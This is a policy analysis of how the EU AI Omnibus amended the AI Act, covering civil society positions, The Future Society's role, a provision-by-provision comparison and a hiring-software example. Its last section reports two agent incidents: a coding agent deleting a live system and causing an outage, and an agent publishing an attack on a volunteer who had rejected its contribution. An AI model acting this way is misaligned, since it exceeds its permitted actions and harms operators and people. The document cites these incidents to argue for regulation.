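TFS's absence does not mean that it changed its mind. Liberties, for example, did not sign the September letter but cited it a few weeks later to support its own argument against delay. It did not sign the February letter either, although it had warned the Commission against weakening the duty to justify exemptions. It later urged lawmakers to reject the omnibus altogether.

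Groups may not sign a letter because they have no time to review it, were not asked, or are working on something else. The European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a briefing for donors, describes civil society as a small community with "scant resources" that had to analyse 300 pages of technical proposals. The fund was appealing for money, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, but TFS's own EU staff amounted to two full-time posts in 2024. TFS may also have signed smaller letters. On 6 May, for instance, BEUC wrote to the EU institutions with three other organisations, which its announcement did not name.

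The lists show that TFS was not a regular member of the coalition. It signed the letter against delay in July 2025, and EDRi, ECNL, Access Now and others led the campaign after that.

### AI safety groups and general-purpose models

The rights groups and TFS also focused on different parts of the Act. Rights groups mostly wrote about systems that make or influence decisions about individuals, such as facial recognition, hiring software and tools that determine access to benefits. When ECNL announced the July letter, its policy expert Karolina Iwanska defended the Act as a law about "truly 'high-risk' AI". TFS has focused mainly on whether developers of GPAI models test for and reduce the most serious risks.

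The division is not absolute. TFS praised the Act's high-risk rules in 2024, and its staff have written about how those rules apply to AI agents. In the September letter, rights groups complained that the GPAI duties had begun before the authorities needed to enforce the Act were in place. But by the end of 2025, the rights groups had more at stake. The GPAI duties, TFS's main area of work, had started on time in August, while the Commission had proposed the delay that worried the rights groups, which mainly affected high-risk systems. This may help explain why TFS was less visible afterwards, though TFS has not given it as a reason.

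Other AI safety organisations took little part in the joint letters. The Future of Life Institute, one of TFS's donors, signed neither the July letter nor any of the five that followed, and appears to have taken no public position of its own on the omnibus. It did follow the subject in its EU AI Act Newsletter, where *Bridging the Atlantic* featured an overview of GPAI enforcement by the institute's researcher Eliška Andrš. Pour Demain, a think tank that works on advanced AI, signed the letter of 8 April on regulated products.

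CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, acted on its own rather than signing the joint letters. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, a newsletter from shortly after the Commission's proposal, it reported that it had publicly opposed the omnibus. Much like the rights groups, it argued that the delay would leave citizens less protected, that providers could exempt their systems without registering them, and that the concession would encourage further demands. CeSIA also accused the Commission of ignoring its power under Article 41 to write common specifications in place of the late standards.

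## How the final law compares with the warnings

To delay the high-risk duties, Parliament and the Council had to adopt the AI Omnibus before 2 August 2026, when the duties were due to start. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Observers expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed it, according to a compliance briefing on Mondaq. Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May.

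Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and “nudifier” app ban* (2026). Opposition had barely grown since March, but many more members abstained. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

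### What changed

The table compares the original Act, the Commission's proposal and the law now in force. The wording of the Act and the proposal comes from *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a side-by-side comparison by the law firm William Fry. The wording of the current law comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the adopted AI Omnibus.

| Provision | Original AI Act | Commission proposal | Law in force |
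|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support exist, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
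| Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Registration in a public database | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| AI literacy | Companies must do their best to ensure that staff know enough | The Commission and governments encourage companies to do so | Companies must support staff learning, but need not guarantee any level |
| Mid-sized companies | No special relief | Simpler documentation and lower maximum fines | As proposed |
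| AI Office powers over AI systems | Supervises systems that a provider builds on its own GPAI model | Sole supervisor of those systems, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines | As proposed, but also covers corporate groups, with more exceptions and detailed powers |
| "Nudifier" systems | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Under the Act's high-risk rules | No change | Mostly under machinery law |

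Parliament and the Council scaled back several of the Commission's concessions. The Commission wanted to end companies' duty to train their staff in AI, but the law firm Cuatrecasas credits Parliament with keeping a softer version of it. Negotiators also cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to four.

The final law keeps the relief for mid-sized companies almost unchanged, despite BEUC's objection. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by EDRi and eight other organisations, says the relief covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover below €150 million. EDRi argues that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of its products. That is true, but the relief mostly affects paperwork and fines, and mid-sized companies must still meet the same requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight.

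### Why the dates are fixed

Under COM(2025) 836, the duties for hiring software and other Annex III systems would have started six months after the Commission decided that companies had adequate support for complying, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or official guidelines. The duties would have started on 2 December 2027 at the latest, even without a decision. A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have brought hiring software under the rules on 1 September. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for hiring software, because the final deadline would have come first.

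Tying the start date to the standards met the complaint that they were missing, but made planning difficult. William Fry pointed out in December 2025 that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would come, and advised companies to keep preparing. Six months' notice was also half the time Kilian and colleagues thought companies needed to apply a standard. Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates.

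Lawmakers chose the Commission's final deadlines, which gave companies certainty and the longest delay available. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, as the drafters expected, the Commission could have taken its decision early in 2027 under its original proposal, and the duties for hiring software might have begun that summer.

The duties will now apply on time even if the standards are late again, unless legislators pass another amendment to postpone them. BEUC had asked for an unconditional date like this as a fallback. Under the new law's preamble, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but there is no consequence if it doesn't.

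### Example: a CV-screening tool

Under the original Act, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. These include checking the training data for bias and enabling a person to oversee the rankings. The company now has until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer (EDRi counts 15 and Raposo 17). Until then, applicants whom the software wrongly rejects can still rely on data protection law, but not on these safeguards.

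Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market before a cut-off date, so the date of the first sale could matter more than the delay. The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, and the new law moves it to the date when the duties begin. According to the preamble of the adopted regulation, one lawful sale before the cut-off covers later sales of the same "type and model". If the company first sells its tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to new employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it first sells the tool in January 2028 instead, it must comply from the start.

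The exemption for older systems has two limits. First, a significant design change after the cut-off triggers the full duties, and software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for years. However, the amended article does not define "significant", so companies and regulators may disagree about whether retraining a model counts. Second, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. People applying to a city council would then have protections that people applying to a private firm with a similar tool might never get.

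EDRi warned that the exemption encourages companies to sell before the deadline. It does, since a company planning a launch in early 2028 now has a reason to bring it forward. The original Act created the same incentive, but hiring tools that reach the market during an additional sixteen months can now qualify. For AI in regulated products, the new wording moves the exemption's cut-off by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although the duties start only one year later than originally planned.

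### The warnings of July 2025

The signatories of the July letter were right to expect a delay. The new date for Annex III systems, about 12 months after the standards are expected, is close to what DIGITALEUROPE had requested. The chief executives who wanted a two-year pause were less successful, because legislators left the GPAI duties unchanged.

**Reopening of substance.** The Commission said in its proposal that the amendments would not affect which systems the Act regulated or what it required of them. The final law affects both, largely because of changes Parliament and the Council added.

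Of the product laws that Parliament had wanted to remove from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, the final deal removed only the one on machinery. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for AI in other products begin. If it does so fully and on time, machinery makers will face much the same requirements under a different law.

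EDRi objects that machinery law was not designed to deal with bias or the surveillance of workers. The adopted text partly addresses this, because the Commission must carry over the Act's requirements on matters such as data governance and human oversight. But the list of provisions to carry over omits the Act's separate duties for organisations, in this case often employers, that use high-risk systems. Software that allocates tasks or monitors staff can still be high-risk under Annex III.

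Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Features that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts software that saves energy in a factory with software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts a machine down. The overheating software clearly remains covered. EDRi expects companies to describe borderline systems as efficiency tools, which is plausible, but the exception for dangerous failures gives regulators good grounds to challenge such descriptions.

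The change to registration is smaller and harder to defend. Providers that exempt their own systems must still register them, but they no longer have to publish the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is sold. Civil society groups had hoped to use the database to find differences between member states, which they cannot do without the list of countries. Registration already cost little, so removing the two entries saves companies almost nothing.

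On other points, legislators reduced duplication without removing a protection. Organisations that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights can now reuse relevant parts of their GDPR assessment, but they must still complete the wider review, which DIGITALEUROPE had wanted to replace. EDRi welcomed this outcome, though it worries that some organisations will treat the GDPR assessment as sufficient.

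The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It said the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options worth comparing. Instead, it offered a staff working document and cited its consultations, including 513 responses to the call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized companies.

Parliament and the Council spent months deciding whether dates should be fixed or conditional, whether to keep registration, and how to regulate machinery, so there were options to compare, contrary to the claim that there were none. An impact assessment could have estimated how many systems would escape the rules under each timetable. The expected savings were modest, at €297 million to €433 million. Even if these were annual, they would be about 1% of the Commission's yearly savings target.

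It is too early to judge the warning about further reopening, but further changes are possible. The Commission plans a "Digital Fitness Check", a review of the EU's digital laws, which Amnesty International fears will support more deregulation. The rest of the Digital Omnibus, on data, privacy and cybersecurity, is still going through the legislative process.

The AI Omnibus also provides for one more round of changes. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where equivalent rules in product law can replace the Act's requirements for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. It can do this through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The new law forbids lowering the overall level of protection, so the outcome will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence.

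### Where the law became stronger

The July signatories did not foresee that reopening the Act would also strengthen it. The most important result for TFS, whose European work centres on the most capable models, may be that legislators left the main GPAI duties in place. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

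The AI Office also gained power over finished products. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the office is now generally the sole supervisor of both. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) lists on-site inspections, binding commitments and fines among the office's new powers. National authorities keep control in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. The Commission estimated that the extra work would require 53 full-time posts and that it could fill only 15 of them by moving existing staff. The adopted law calls for "adequate resources" but leaves funding to the normal budget process, so the office could still have more work than it can handle.

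The ban on "nudifier" systems was not in the Commission's proposal. It covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell a system designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it for lack of reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. EDRi accepts that the harm is severe, but thinks the wording could cover lawful adult content. It also points out that Article 112 of the Act already provides a procedure for reviewing the list of banned practices. That procedure could have allowed more consultation, though probably not a ban by December 2026.

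A less prominent improvement helps companies that build on other companies' technology. Suppliers of AI models must now agree in writing to give makers of high-risk systems the information and technical access they need to comply, and regulators can fine suppliers that do not. Legislators had to reopen the Act to make this change, which DLA Piper considers one of the most important in the law.

### The verdicts

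EDRi and its partners concluded that the Commission should never have proposed the omnibus and that Parliament should have rejected it. They acknowledged that legislators had kept registration and the fundamental rights assessments, but described this as damage control. They also questioned whether the result was simpler, arguing that much now depends on future guidance and, more persuasively, that machinery will follow a separate path.

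Businesses were dissatisfied for the opposite reason. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) relays *Politico*'s interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's simplification drive slow, costly and complicated. A representative of the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that it was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. These complaints cover about a dozen omnibus bills, in fields from defence to agriculture, so they are little evidence about the AI Omnibus in particular.

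Raposo, a legal scholar, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. The omnibus did keep most of the requirements she considers excessive. Her description fits the requirements for the CV-screening tool, which are almost the same as before, but not their timing, because a tool that reaches the market before December 2027 may never have to meet them. DLA Piper's judgement that the omnibus neither suspends the Act nor deregulates wholesale is more accurate, but it understates how much the exemption could harm job applicants.

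### The Future Society's call for change

TFS does not appear to have published an assessment of the final deal. Its Press Room lists no statement on it, but does list *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, which TFS staff members Gardhouse and Oueslati published on 5 May 2026, two days before negotiators reached agreement. They argued that the Act applies to AI agents in principle but "falls short in practice". A year earlier, TFS had stressed that the Act already covered agents through its rules for both models and systems.

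Gardhouse and Oueslati began with recent failures. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. In February 2026, another agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The article then set out problems in five areas:

- **Performance:** The Act requires accuracy, but many tasks have no single correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance, for example, has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention.
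- **Misuse:** Developers of the most powerful models must address misuse, while companies that build agents on those models face only general cybersecurity requirements. The Act's examples of attacks do not include hidden instructions on a web page that hijack an agent.
- **Privacy:** The Act's data rules assume a fixed set of data that a company can check before release, whereas agents keep collecting data as they work.
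- **Equity:** The fundamental rights assessment does not cover many private employers, and it is periodic rather than continuous.
- **Oversight:** An agent may place orders or move money faster than a person can intervene.

The remedies they proposed are compatible with opposing a reopening of the Act, because none requires changing it. They asked the standards committee to explain how human oversight, data management and accuracy should work for agents. They also asked the AI Office to clarify how model developers should assess the risks of agents, prevent loss of control and deal with harm from interactions between agents.

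Standards and guidance cannot fix some of the problems the article described, however. A technical standard cannot make private employers carry out an assessment that the Act does not require of them, and guidance cannot give agent companies a legal duty to prevent misuse that the Act places only on model developers. In the longer paper behind the article, Gardhouse and colleagues went further. They concluded that policymakers "will need to change course, and soon", and argued that rules built around individual models and systems will probably fail to address the risks of agents in use.

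The letter TFS signed in July 2025 rejected "any attempt" to reopen the law, which is difficult to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, although TFS could reasonably oppose a reopening driven by requests for lighter rules and still want a stronger Act later. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues had warned that companies building agents may not get the information they need from model developers. The omnibus addressed part of that problem for high-risk systems by placing a new duty on model suppliers, the kind of amendment the July signatories had opposed.

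The delay may also help TFS staff get the agent standards they wanted before the high-risk duties begin. The original dates left no time for this, but the standards committee now has until December 2027.
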